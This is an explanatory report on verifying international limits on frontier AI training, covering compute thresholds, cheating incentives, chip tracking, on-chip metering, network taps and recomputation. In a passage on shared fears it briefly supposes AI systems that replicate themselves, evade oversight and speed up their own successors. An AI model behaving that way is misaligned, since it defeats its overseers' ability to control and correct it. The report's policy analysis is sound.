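# Whether binding limits on frontier AI must wait for mature verification technology

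## What would be limited, and what does it mean to verify a limit?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A binding limit is a restriction on that work that a state accepts as an obligation to other states, as states have done with nuclear tests and missile launchers. Several research groups have drafted such agreements since 2023, but no governments have signed one. Part of the dispute about these drafts concerns verification, which means judging from evidence whether another party is keeping an agreement. One question is whether the technology for verification has to exist before anyone signs.

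### Compute, and why the drafts limit it

Developers train a frontier model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations over a body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that the field's term "compute" covers both the hardware and the amount of calculation. Calculation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A training run's total is given in FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster of chips is given in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse, and a treaty could cap either.

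The arithmetic runs on AI chips, processors that do very many simple calculations at once. The usual unit of computing capacity is the "H100-equivalent", the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that roughly 20 million AI chips had shipped by late 2025 and that a single chip draws around 1,000 watts. Developers install the chips in data centers with enough power and cooling to run them. By Epoch AI's figures, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s and needs about 1.1 gigawatts. OpenAI was using some 1.7 million H100-equivalents across all its work at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

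A total amount of computation can be converted into a number of chips running for a given time, and vice versa. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, calculates that 16 H100 chips would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a working speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. At that speed, 1,000 chips would finish in under twelve days, and 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a little under four months. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, though some newer runs may well be larger.

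There are practical reasons to limit compute, even though the worry is about what the systems can do. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives three properties of compute that data, algorithms and finished models lack. It is detectable, because training needs physical facilities that consume a lot of power; excludable, because a government can withhold chips; and quantifiable. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that compute is necessary, since frontier training needs huge amounts of it and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It also helps that few companies make the hardware. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory for them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines.

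A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. MIRI argues that by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one.

Compute is still only a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two changes over time. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), cites a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that trend continued, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. MIRI thinks the recent trend is faster.

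### Four kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a ban on training runs above a compute threshold. An early proposal, *Taking control* (2023), recommended a worldwide cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, which it described as "around the size of ChatGPT". Later proposals differ widely on the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four specify thresholds: MIRI's draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for twenty years; and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which Anthony Aguirre revised in 2025.

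| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Licensing or monitoring of runs above | Limits on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licensing above 10¹⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, licensing above 10¹⁸ |

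The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less definite than it looks. They mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, with closer scrutiny above it, and leave later revisions to an expert panel.

The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand and amount to different policies. A cap at 10²⁷ FLOP is about twice the Grok 4 figure, so it would stop the next steps up in scale but still allow runs as large as those already done. A cap at 10²⁴ would forbid developers to repeat some past runs, because Scher and colleagues put the open model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. A run at their 10²⁴ threshold would cost around a million dollars. They chose it because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and they would rather set the limit too low than too high. A lower cap is harder to verify. MIRI concedes that a run on 100,000 chips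 is much more noticeable than one on 1,000, and that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

A duty to declare runs is milder. Developers may train, but above some size they must tell an authority first and perhaps get its approval. *Keep the Future Human* would start with a United States register of all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and later add reports to an international agency. Some domestic laws already use similar thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53, as the National Law Review summarises it, covers developers of models above 10²⁶. A 2023 US executive order also set a reporting threshold, until the order was revoked in January 2025. Ansari points out that the EU and US rules relied on figures the developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. That may be enough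 for a regulator that can issue subpoenas, but a foreign government has no such power.

States could also cap hardware by limiting how many chips a party may make or hold, or how large a data center may be. Al Ramiah and colleagues include production caps among their measures. Scher and colleagues would ban concentrations above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. *Keep the Future Human* would cap the speed at which anyone may run an AI system at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s at the working speed above. Hardware caps cover work that a cap on single training runs misses. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. A per-run threshold would not limit much of the rest, which went to other work such as experiments.

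The remaining kind is a limit on pace. Compute for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and an agreement could let the ceiling rise more slowly, on a fixed schedule. But that would slow only one source of progress, because better algorithms raise capability without extra chips. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research, which they admit are controversial and normally a bad idea. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. *Keep the Future Human* would let the international agency lower the compute cap to compensate for better algorithms. Unlike a restriction on research, a lower cap still applies to something physical and countable.

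### What checking a limit involves

Monitoring means gathering evidence, verification means judging from that evidence whether a party has complied, and enforcement means making a party comply or responding to a violation. If a satellite photographs a new building with an unusually large cooling plant, that is monitoring. Officials who compare the photograph with the other side's declarations and conclude that the building is an undeclared data center are verifying, and any sanctions they then impose are enforcement. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw a similar distinction using taxes, treating an employer's withholding of tax from wages as part of enforcement and a later audit as verification. One device can both monitor and enforce. A chip that counted its own operations would supply evidence, and if it also halted at a set total, it would enforce the limit.

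*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for the methods. It treats verification as the ability to detect non-compliance by a party that is trying to hide it. Detection should be reliable and should come before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. The paper singles out two violations: data centers that break the agreed rules, and forbidden training runs, which may take place inside a known data center.

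Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into locating the chips that already exist, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and watching what the chips in monitored facilities do. These tasks call for different evidence. Checking declared sites, however skillfully, will not reveal hidden capacity, meaning chips or data centers that a party has not declared. Technical work tends to address one task at a time. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers raw evidence of how a cluster uses its compute but leaves the prevention of undeclared compute outside its scope.

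Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods into three classes according to whose cooperation each one needs.

National technical means require little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion. The term comes from arms control, where it covers a state's own intelligence collection, such as satellites and signals interception. Wasil and colleagues use it somewhat more broadly, to include remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

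Access-dependent methods are inspections that the suspected country must allow. Inspectors would visit data centers, chip factories and AI developers, where they might interview staff and read training records.

Hardware-dependent methods need rules about the chips themselves, so they also need chipmakers to cooperate. Wasil and colleagues give the examples of chips that report their location and chips that report unauthorised use.

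The classes of verification methods depend on each other. An inspector can count the racks in a declared data center, but Wasil and colleagues note that finding a forbidden training run there would probably require chips that log their activity. They think no single method is foolproof and hope that combining methods will let each cover another's gaps.

### What "mature" could mean

The claim that verification technology must be mature before states sign is hard to assess without a definition of "mature." At minimum, it could mean that the technology works in a laboratory. Ansari rates hardware mechanisms on a scale of this kind, adapted from engineering's technology readiness levels. The lowest level covers speculative ideas with no clear route to implementation. The next covers plausible mechanisms that lack a working prototype, followed by those that need engineering effort but no fundamental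 research, and finally those with functional prototypes or production systems.

A verification method that works in cooperative settings may fail against someone trying to evade it. Ansari's example is software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. It reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs in settings where nobody was trying to fool it, but no one has systematically tested it against users who disguise their workloads. Ansari therefore gives it two ratings, a higher one for cooperative environments and a lower one for uncooperative environments, which is the one a treaty needs.

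"Mature" could also mean installed at scale. A feature that passes every test is of little use to a treaty while most of the relevant chips lack it. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, so even if every new chip had a reporting feature from tomorrow, developers could keep training frontier models on older chips without one for years, unless someone retrofitted them.

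A verification method's maturity also depends on whether each side trusts it. Chinese officials may suspect a back door in a security processor that American engineers consider sound, and vice versa. Al Ramiah and colleagues would publish the designs so that every party can examine them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* tries to remove the need for a processor that both sides trust. Trust is hardly a problem for national technical means, because each state relies on its own satellites and analysts. A method can therefore be mature in one sense and far from mature in another, and people who disagree about whether the technology is ready sometimes mean different things by "ready".

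### The two positions

One position is that no state will accept binding limits until chip-level mechanisms, inspections and compute accounting (tracking how many AI chips exist, who holds them and what they have computed) can catch cheating. On this view, governments should develop and prove the technology before signing an agreement.

The other position is that states can start with partly verifiable limits, meaning that they would probably detect large violations but might miss smaller or well-hidden ones. States would rely on national intelligence at first and improve verification over time. The model is SALT I, the 1972 agreements on strategic nuclear arms, under which the United States and the Soviet Union monitored compliance with satellites.

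## Why might states refuse to sign until cheating can be caught?

The case for waiting starts with how much a state might gain by cheating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced far faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. If so, a state that secretly trained one forbidden model could use it to develop a better one, and its lead might widen. The gain could also be military. An essay on the national security site Lawfare opposes an AI race but accepts that the winner might get unassailable military dominance, and that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out.

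A state that keeps to an agreement is the one harmed if the other side cheats. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, describes this risk for both countries in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose a strategic advantage. If China restrains its developers but believes American labs are secretly continuing, it has a strong reason to defect. She concludes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

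Detection may also come too late. If a large training run takes about four months, as in the earlier example of 100,000 chips, an intelligence service that needed six months to confirm a violation would do so only after the model was trained. A trained model is a set of files, so by then the violator could have copied it to other sites, and shutting down the original data center would not undo the violation.

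A government may refuse to sign a treaty if it expects cheating to go unnoticed. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the problem with a simple model of two sides deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a side that builds alone can take 2 from the other. If neither builds, both stay at zero. If only one builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. A treaty changes these payoffs only if breaking it brings a penalty, and the other side cannot penalize a violation it never notices.

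### A small model of the decision

How good does detection have to be? The figures in this model are invented and only show how the quantities trade off.

Take first a state that has signed and is thinking of cheating. If it complies, it gains nothing and loses nothing. If it cheats, it gains G when nobody detects it and loses L when the other side catches it, which happens with probability p. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. That is negative, and a calculating state will comply, when

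p > G / (G + L).

If the gain from cheating undetected equals the loss from being caught, the probability of detection has to exceed 0.5 to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, the probability has to exceed 0.9, and at ninety-nine times it has to exceed 0.99. So anyone who believes the gain is enormous compared with any likely loss should also believe that verification has to be nearly perfect.

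The honest party has a different calculation. Let V be what it gains from mutual restraint, q the chance that the other side cheats, and H the harm it suffers if the other side gets away with it. It should sign when V is larger than q(1 − p)H. With V = 10, q = 0.2 and p = 0.6, the results depend heavily on H:

| Harm from undetected cheating (H) | Expected harm at p = 0.6 | Decision | p needed to sign |
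|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | Signs | Above 0.5 |
| 200 | 16 | Refuses | Above 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 80 | Refuses | Above 0.95 |

The rule slightly overstates the case for signing because it omits the honest party's loss of V when the other side cheats undetected. Correcting for that lowers V from 10 to 9.2 and doesn't change any of the decisions in the table.

Treating q as fixed is less safe, since the chance that the other side cheats depends on p, its chance of getting caught. Suppose p is 0.6 and the gain from undetected cheating is nine times the loss from getting caught. A calculating rival will comply only if p is above 0.9, so it will certainly cheat, and q is 1 instead of 0.2. The expected harm at H = 100 is then 40, and the honest party refuses a deal that looked acceptable when q was 0.2. If p rises to 0.95, the rival has no reason to cheat. Even if there is still a 0.2 chance that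 it cheats through misjudgment, the expected harm drops to 1. Better detection therefore makes cheating both less likely and more likely to be caught, which is probably the best argument for developing the technology before anyone signs.

### What the numbers should measure

The model gives firm answers only because its inputs are firm. Much of the disagreement about waiting is really about those inputs.

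V and H have to be measured against an unrestrained race, because refusing to sign leads to that race and not to a safe world in which nobody builds dangerous AI. Suppose that undetected cheating leaves the honest party 210 worse off than mutual restraint would. If an open race is only 10 worse than mutual restraint, then V is 10, H is 200, and the state refuses at p = 0.6. If the race is 110 worse, then V is 110 and H is 100. With the same detection technology, the expected harm is now 8 against a benefit of 110, so the state signs easily.

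How bad a race looks to a government depends partly on whether it expects to win. Another essay on Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest for powerful military technology is, because cooperation can preserve the balance of power. A government that thinks it is well ahead has less to gain from a truce and can demand stricter verification. Anthropic's 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028 argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and should not squander it. A reader who accepts that will put V fairly low for the United States.

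The problem is different for China. The law scholar Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Such a threat would make having no deal worse for China, which would raise its V without any new verification technology.

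The probability p has to be the chance of detecting a violation in time to act on it. If a monitoring system eventually finds 90% of violations, but finds a third of those only after the model is finished, p is 0.6 for the honest party. Late detection can still deter a would-be cheater, who may fear sanctions a year afterwards, but it doesn't protect the honest party. It also stops deterring if the new model makes the violator too strong to punish.

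L, the loss to a state caught cheating, depends on what happens after a violation. If the parties deal with each other only once, it may be no more than embarrassment. If they expect to deal with each other for years, a cheater also risks losing the future benefits of the agreement. Suppose a state would gain 90 by cheating, and each further year of mutual restraint is worth 10 to it. If the agreement has a 90% chance of surviving each year, the state can expect nine more years, so L is 90 and p, the chance of being caught, needs to exceed only 0.5. If the yearly chance of survival is 50%, it can expect one more year, so L is 10 and p has to exceed 0.9. An agreement that nobody expects to last therefore needs much more reliable verification.

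Retaliation can raise L further if governments carry it out. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US security think tank, doubts that retaliation would work against China. NIPP (2026) argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to prevent other parties from enforcing them. On that view, L is low even when everyone can see the violation. Better sensors would not help much, since the evidence was often available in the trade cases and the difficulty was acting on it.

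The gain G is the most disputed quantity. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. An advantage in cyberattacks that the other side cannot detect or repair would matter a great deal, while a lead on a benchmark might vanish with the next model release. He adds that AI-driven drones need factories, minerals, energy and trained people, none of which a secret training run supplies. These are good questions, and people who argue for waiting often skip them. His points are less reassuring if AI speeds up AI research as much as Amodei believes, because a short lead could then turn into a long one.

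G also falls if the cheater fears what it is building. Suppose a forbidden model is worth 90 to a state if it keeps control and −360 if it loses control, and the state sees a 20% chance of losing control. The expected gain is 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 360, which is zero, so the state has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. Scher and colleagues, who regard a halt as the only acceptable answer to the risk of AI takeover, think roughly this way about superintelligence. Wagman relies on a narrower shared fear. She says neither Washington nor Beijing benefits from losing control of systems that can replicate themselves, evade oversight or speed up the development of their own successors.

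If the fear is strong enough on both sides, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each side would rather cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and defect if it expects the other to defect. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable. Verification is also easier, because it only has to reassure states that already want to comply. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a state that expects it from the other, so Wagman's condition about confidence still applies.

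American officials cannot measure how worried Chinese leaders are about losing control of AI, so they have to guess. Amodei's guess is pessimistic. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend.) The journalist Alex Shultz, in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), replies that Amodei has no evidence that the Chinese side is indifferent, as he implies, and that the American companies are not so careful themselves. If Shultz is right about both countries, each government has reason to worry about its own developers as well as its rival's.

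### Who asks for verification first, and how much

Amodei is the best-known person to make verification a condition of a global agreement. His September essay proposes "pacing", by which he means taking enough time to align and safeguard models, without halting training or technical progress. The plan has three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
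2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

Amodei lists global coordination third, but adds that the steps do not have to happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others. He calls the embedded evaluators the key step for making commitments verifiable. Wagman observes that such evaluators address the problem inside a company but not the one between rival states, because they do not tell Washington what is happening in China.

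Geoffrey Douglas, a critic of the plan, summarises Amodei's standard for an international deal in *AI: Between Two Monsters* (2026), a commentary for the conservative Patriot Post. An agreement would have to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic, because a secret violation could dramatically tilt the balance of power. The model gives the same result, because a narrow agreement has a low H, which a state can accept with fairly poor detection. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS News the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to produce biological weapons. On Amodei's view, therefore, some agreements could come early, but a broad limit on frontier AI could not.

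Amodei repeated the condition in a post on X on December 6, 2026. *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we should do it" if a pause were truly global, verifiable and included China. He thought such a pause very unlikely, and even less likely to last long, but said that governments should try. He opposed a pause by the American industry alone, according to a Reuters report carried as *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (The Express Tribune, 2026). He thought a looser slowdown was more realistic, in which democracies constrain China through security and export controls while China limits its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. Such a slowdown would not need a treaty or verification, since each side would be acting for its own reasons.

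Amodei does not want all restraint to wait, either. Shultz quotes him as saying that American companies can slow down, but only within the lead they hold over authoritarian regimes. Douglas objects that the United States would still have to hold back before it can know whether China will do the same. The objection has some force if the lead is hard to measure, which is likely when both sides keep their best models secret. Amodei also has a commercial interest in parts of the plan, because the export controls he recommends and a crackdown on training models on American models' outputs would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

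Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026) that verification technology could let both countries pace automated AI development without naively trusting each other. Amodo is building a pilot system of this kind, so it stands to benefit if governments agree. In its examples, governments might want to prove to each other that a set of chips is running finished models and not training new ones, that a training run is using the agreed code and data, or that the model a company uses for its internal research has passed certain safety tests. They would prove these claims without revealing model weights or customer data, which matters because monitoring can expose secrets. Amodo also expects the technology to develop incrementally and to work alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits, which falls well short of demanding a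 finished system before talks begin.

Security writers differ on how much verification they demand. NIPP is the most pessimistic, and expects AI regulations, particularly those that China proposes, to disadvantage the United States. Its argument is closer to "do not sign" than to "wait", because it rests on enforcement and would still apply if detection improved greatly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Amodei cites with approval, has warned of the danger of China leading in AI. His warning supports a high H, but does not by itself establish how much verification would be enough.

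Wagman sets a lower standard. She calls perfect verification impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying becomes the rational choice, which is the condition on p, G and L in the model. She would also have states agree in advance on warning signs and slow specified work when those signs appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself or an unusual jump in compute use. The parties would have less to restrict at first, but someone would still have to observe the warning signs in the other country.

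Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, take a milder position still. They write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification can give countries greater confidence in shared commitments and could expand the scope for cooperation. On this view, better verification is a reason to attempt more ambitious agreements, which leaves room for modest ones in the meantime. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, focuses on getting the technology built, and recommends a consortium of government and industry, shared hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data center. Someone could support all of these measures and still want to sign an agreement immediately.

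The strictest version of the position is that a deal with China needs futuristic technology to make it cheat-proof. Neither Amodei nor Amodo goes quite that far. Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety attribute the view to sceptics in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), and reject it. They say that the United States and China could instead give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This still depends on catching cheats, but it replaces most of the engineering problem with a political one, since both governments would have to let the auditors in.

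## How close to use are hardware mechanisms, compute accounting and inspections?

Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research and development, but that access, such as physical inspection of data centers, can often replace the missing technology. Much of their hope for an agreement depends on this substitution. They assume the methods must work against a state with money and skilled engineers that has decided to cheat. Against such a state, methods for locating chips are much closer to use than methods for determining what the chips are computing.

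### Tracking chips from the factory

A chip registry gives each AI chip a unique identifier and keeps a record of its owner and location. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, monitors check that every new chip is accounted for by following it through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. States refuse transfers anywhere else by default. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today because so few factories make the parts and because governments could halt production if tracking failed. Ansari thinks registries still need engineering work, but considers customs data analysis usable now.

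If a chip registry opened tomorrow, some 20 million chips would already have been sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The other 3.36 million are split between smaller companies and unknown owners, so hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, are untraced. Even hundreds of thousands could be enough for a very large training run. States would have to declare their existing chips on joining, and intelligence agencies would have to find any they left out.

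*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ten methods that the United States could use within about a year to enforce its export controls, and that might later serve a treaty. It rates document checks low in effectiveness because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. Nvidia's chips also reach customers through server builders, a few large distributors and a scattered network of small resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, holds licensing and shipping records, but these show cumulative shipments, not which chips are in a given building today. But BIS already requires one class of approved data center operators to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

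The obstacle to a worldwide inventory of chips, servers and cooling equipment is mostly institutional, because the list itself is not hard to compile. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, with possible AI equivalents. It rates the feasibility of hardware inventories as low because no international body has the power to demand them.

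### Checking where a chip is

Some AI chips can help prove their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A slow reply proves little, because network delays have many causes. The method can confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is, but it can't find one that has disappeared.

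Engineers have prototyped a rudimentary version of location verification on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. At the 2022 price, $12.5 million would buy about 370 H100s. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification on exported AI chips.

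The checks cannot locate a chip while it is in a crate or a warehouse. They also depend on the secret key, and MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report warns that chipmakers did not design current security to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and faking the location. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method highly effective for export enforcement, but under a treaty it has to work against governments as well as smugglers.

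They also suggest a cheap alternative that needs no new electronics. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Data centers already replace some of their chips; one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If 1% of registered chips have gone missing, 300 random requests have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the registry lists a hundred thousand chips or ten million. The sample can only include registered chips, and the United States and China would have to agree on who receives the shipped chips.

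### Reports and limits built into the chip

Attestation may partly show what a chip is computing, which the chip's location does not. In attestation, the chip produces a signed report about its hardware and software. This is part of confidential computing, a commercial security feature that isolates a computation so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. In principle, a developer could use attestation to prove that it had run a certain safety test or stayed below a compute threshold, without revealing the model.

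An essay on Lawfare argues that confidential computing is probably enough to get verification started. It cites a pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and says that others could apply the approach at scale today. Ansari, however, thinks treaty-grade versions still need research. He reported in April 2026 that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet cover many chips working together, as a frontier training run requires. The two judgments are compatible because helping a willing company prove something about one finished model is a much smaller job than proving to a suspicious government what 100,000 chips did for four months.

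Usage limits go further, because a chip with a built-in meter would slow down or stop at a licensed total. Ansari describes three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, each shut off a piece of essential circuitry when a license runs out. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors, they would add about 0.5% to an H100's 80 billion transistors.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors everything that passes in and out of the AI chip. This is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure.
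- Software reads the performance counters that H100s already contain. This would be cheapest, but engineers made those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest choice against a determined cheat.

He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip metering, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the separate processor in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips, which would avoid much of the wait for new ones. But Ansari quotes the processor's designers, who expect early versions to compromise on security and say that strong physical protection could take several years.

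A government has to be able to trust a meter it did not build, however well made the meter is. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, and chip companies guard their designs closely. They see more promise in separate devices outside the chip. These do not need the most advanced factories, so the two sides could build them together or test them thoroughly. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused effort, compared with several years for a new on-chip feature.

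### Watching a cluster from outside the chip

A network tap copies the data on a cable without interrupting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* sets out how taps on every cable into and out of a data center could support an audit without exposing the operator's secrets:

1. A device at the tap computes a hash of each batch of data, a short string that changes if the data change, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
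2. The operator stores the original data.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility that both sides have checked.
4. Computers there confirm that the data fit the hashes and that the declared work would have produced them.

Each side gets its own copy of the relevant signals through optical splitters, which divide a beam of light. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much data the site handles. If only 0.01% are false, that chance falls to about 27%.

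The designers had built no hardware when they published in June 2026. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits. Other teams have built related devices that work at that speed, and the designers expect a small team to need a few months to produce a demonstration. Taps at the edge show only what leaves the building, so they would not directly reveal forbidden work whose results stayed inside. Because a model's outputs vary slightly between runs, the checks must also tolerate small mismatches. In the designers' worst case, that tolerance would let someone leak a one-terabyte model from a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips in under three days.

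Power monitoring is cruder, but Ansari rates it as usable now for spotting large clusters. Operators already meter their sites, long training runs draw high, steady power, and verifiers can roughly estimate FLOP from energy use. Power monitoring cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms.

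Verifiers could also restrict what a cluster can do. Training across many chips requires exchanging a lot of data between them, whereas answering text questions requires much less. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow links to anything outside it. They think minor changes to existing technology would suffice, given physical access and monitoring, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Ansari is more doubtful. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and if that technique keeps improving, slow links will restrict training less and less. It is not clear that the technique can keep up with frontier training.

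### Repeating part of a declared run

In recomputation, a verifier checks a declared training run by repeating samples of it. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's internal numbers and records which data it used. The verifier picks two saved versions, repeats the training between them and checks that the result matches the later version. If it does, the developer probably did the work it declared.

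Someone has to own the computers that repeat the computations. Repeating 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so the verification facility would itself reach the threshold of the strictest proposed ban. Both sides would also have to trust the facility with their most valuable models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Ansari classes these protocols as needing research. Small differences between runs are another difficulty, but they seem to be becoming less of a problem. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that makes a large model's computations exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

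Recomputation checks declared work and cannot by itself reveal an undeclared run on the same chips. Compute accounting is meant to fill that gap. The verifier works out how many chip-hours a site had available, subtracts those it has confirmed, and checks whether the rest would be enough for a violation. If a site has 100,000 H100s and the verifier confirms 95% of a year's chip-hours, the other 5% equals 5,000 chips running all year, or about 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP at the working speed used earlier. That is well below a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP but 160 times a ban at 10²⁴. To rule out a 10²⁴ FLOP run over the year, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.03% of the hours. Accounting that precise seems a long way off, but 95% might be enough for a looser cap at a site of this size.

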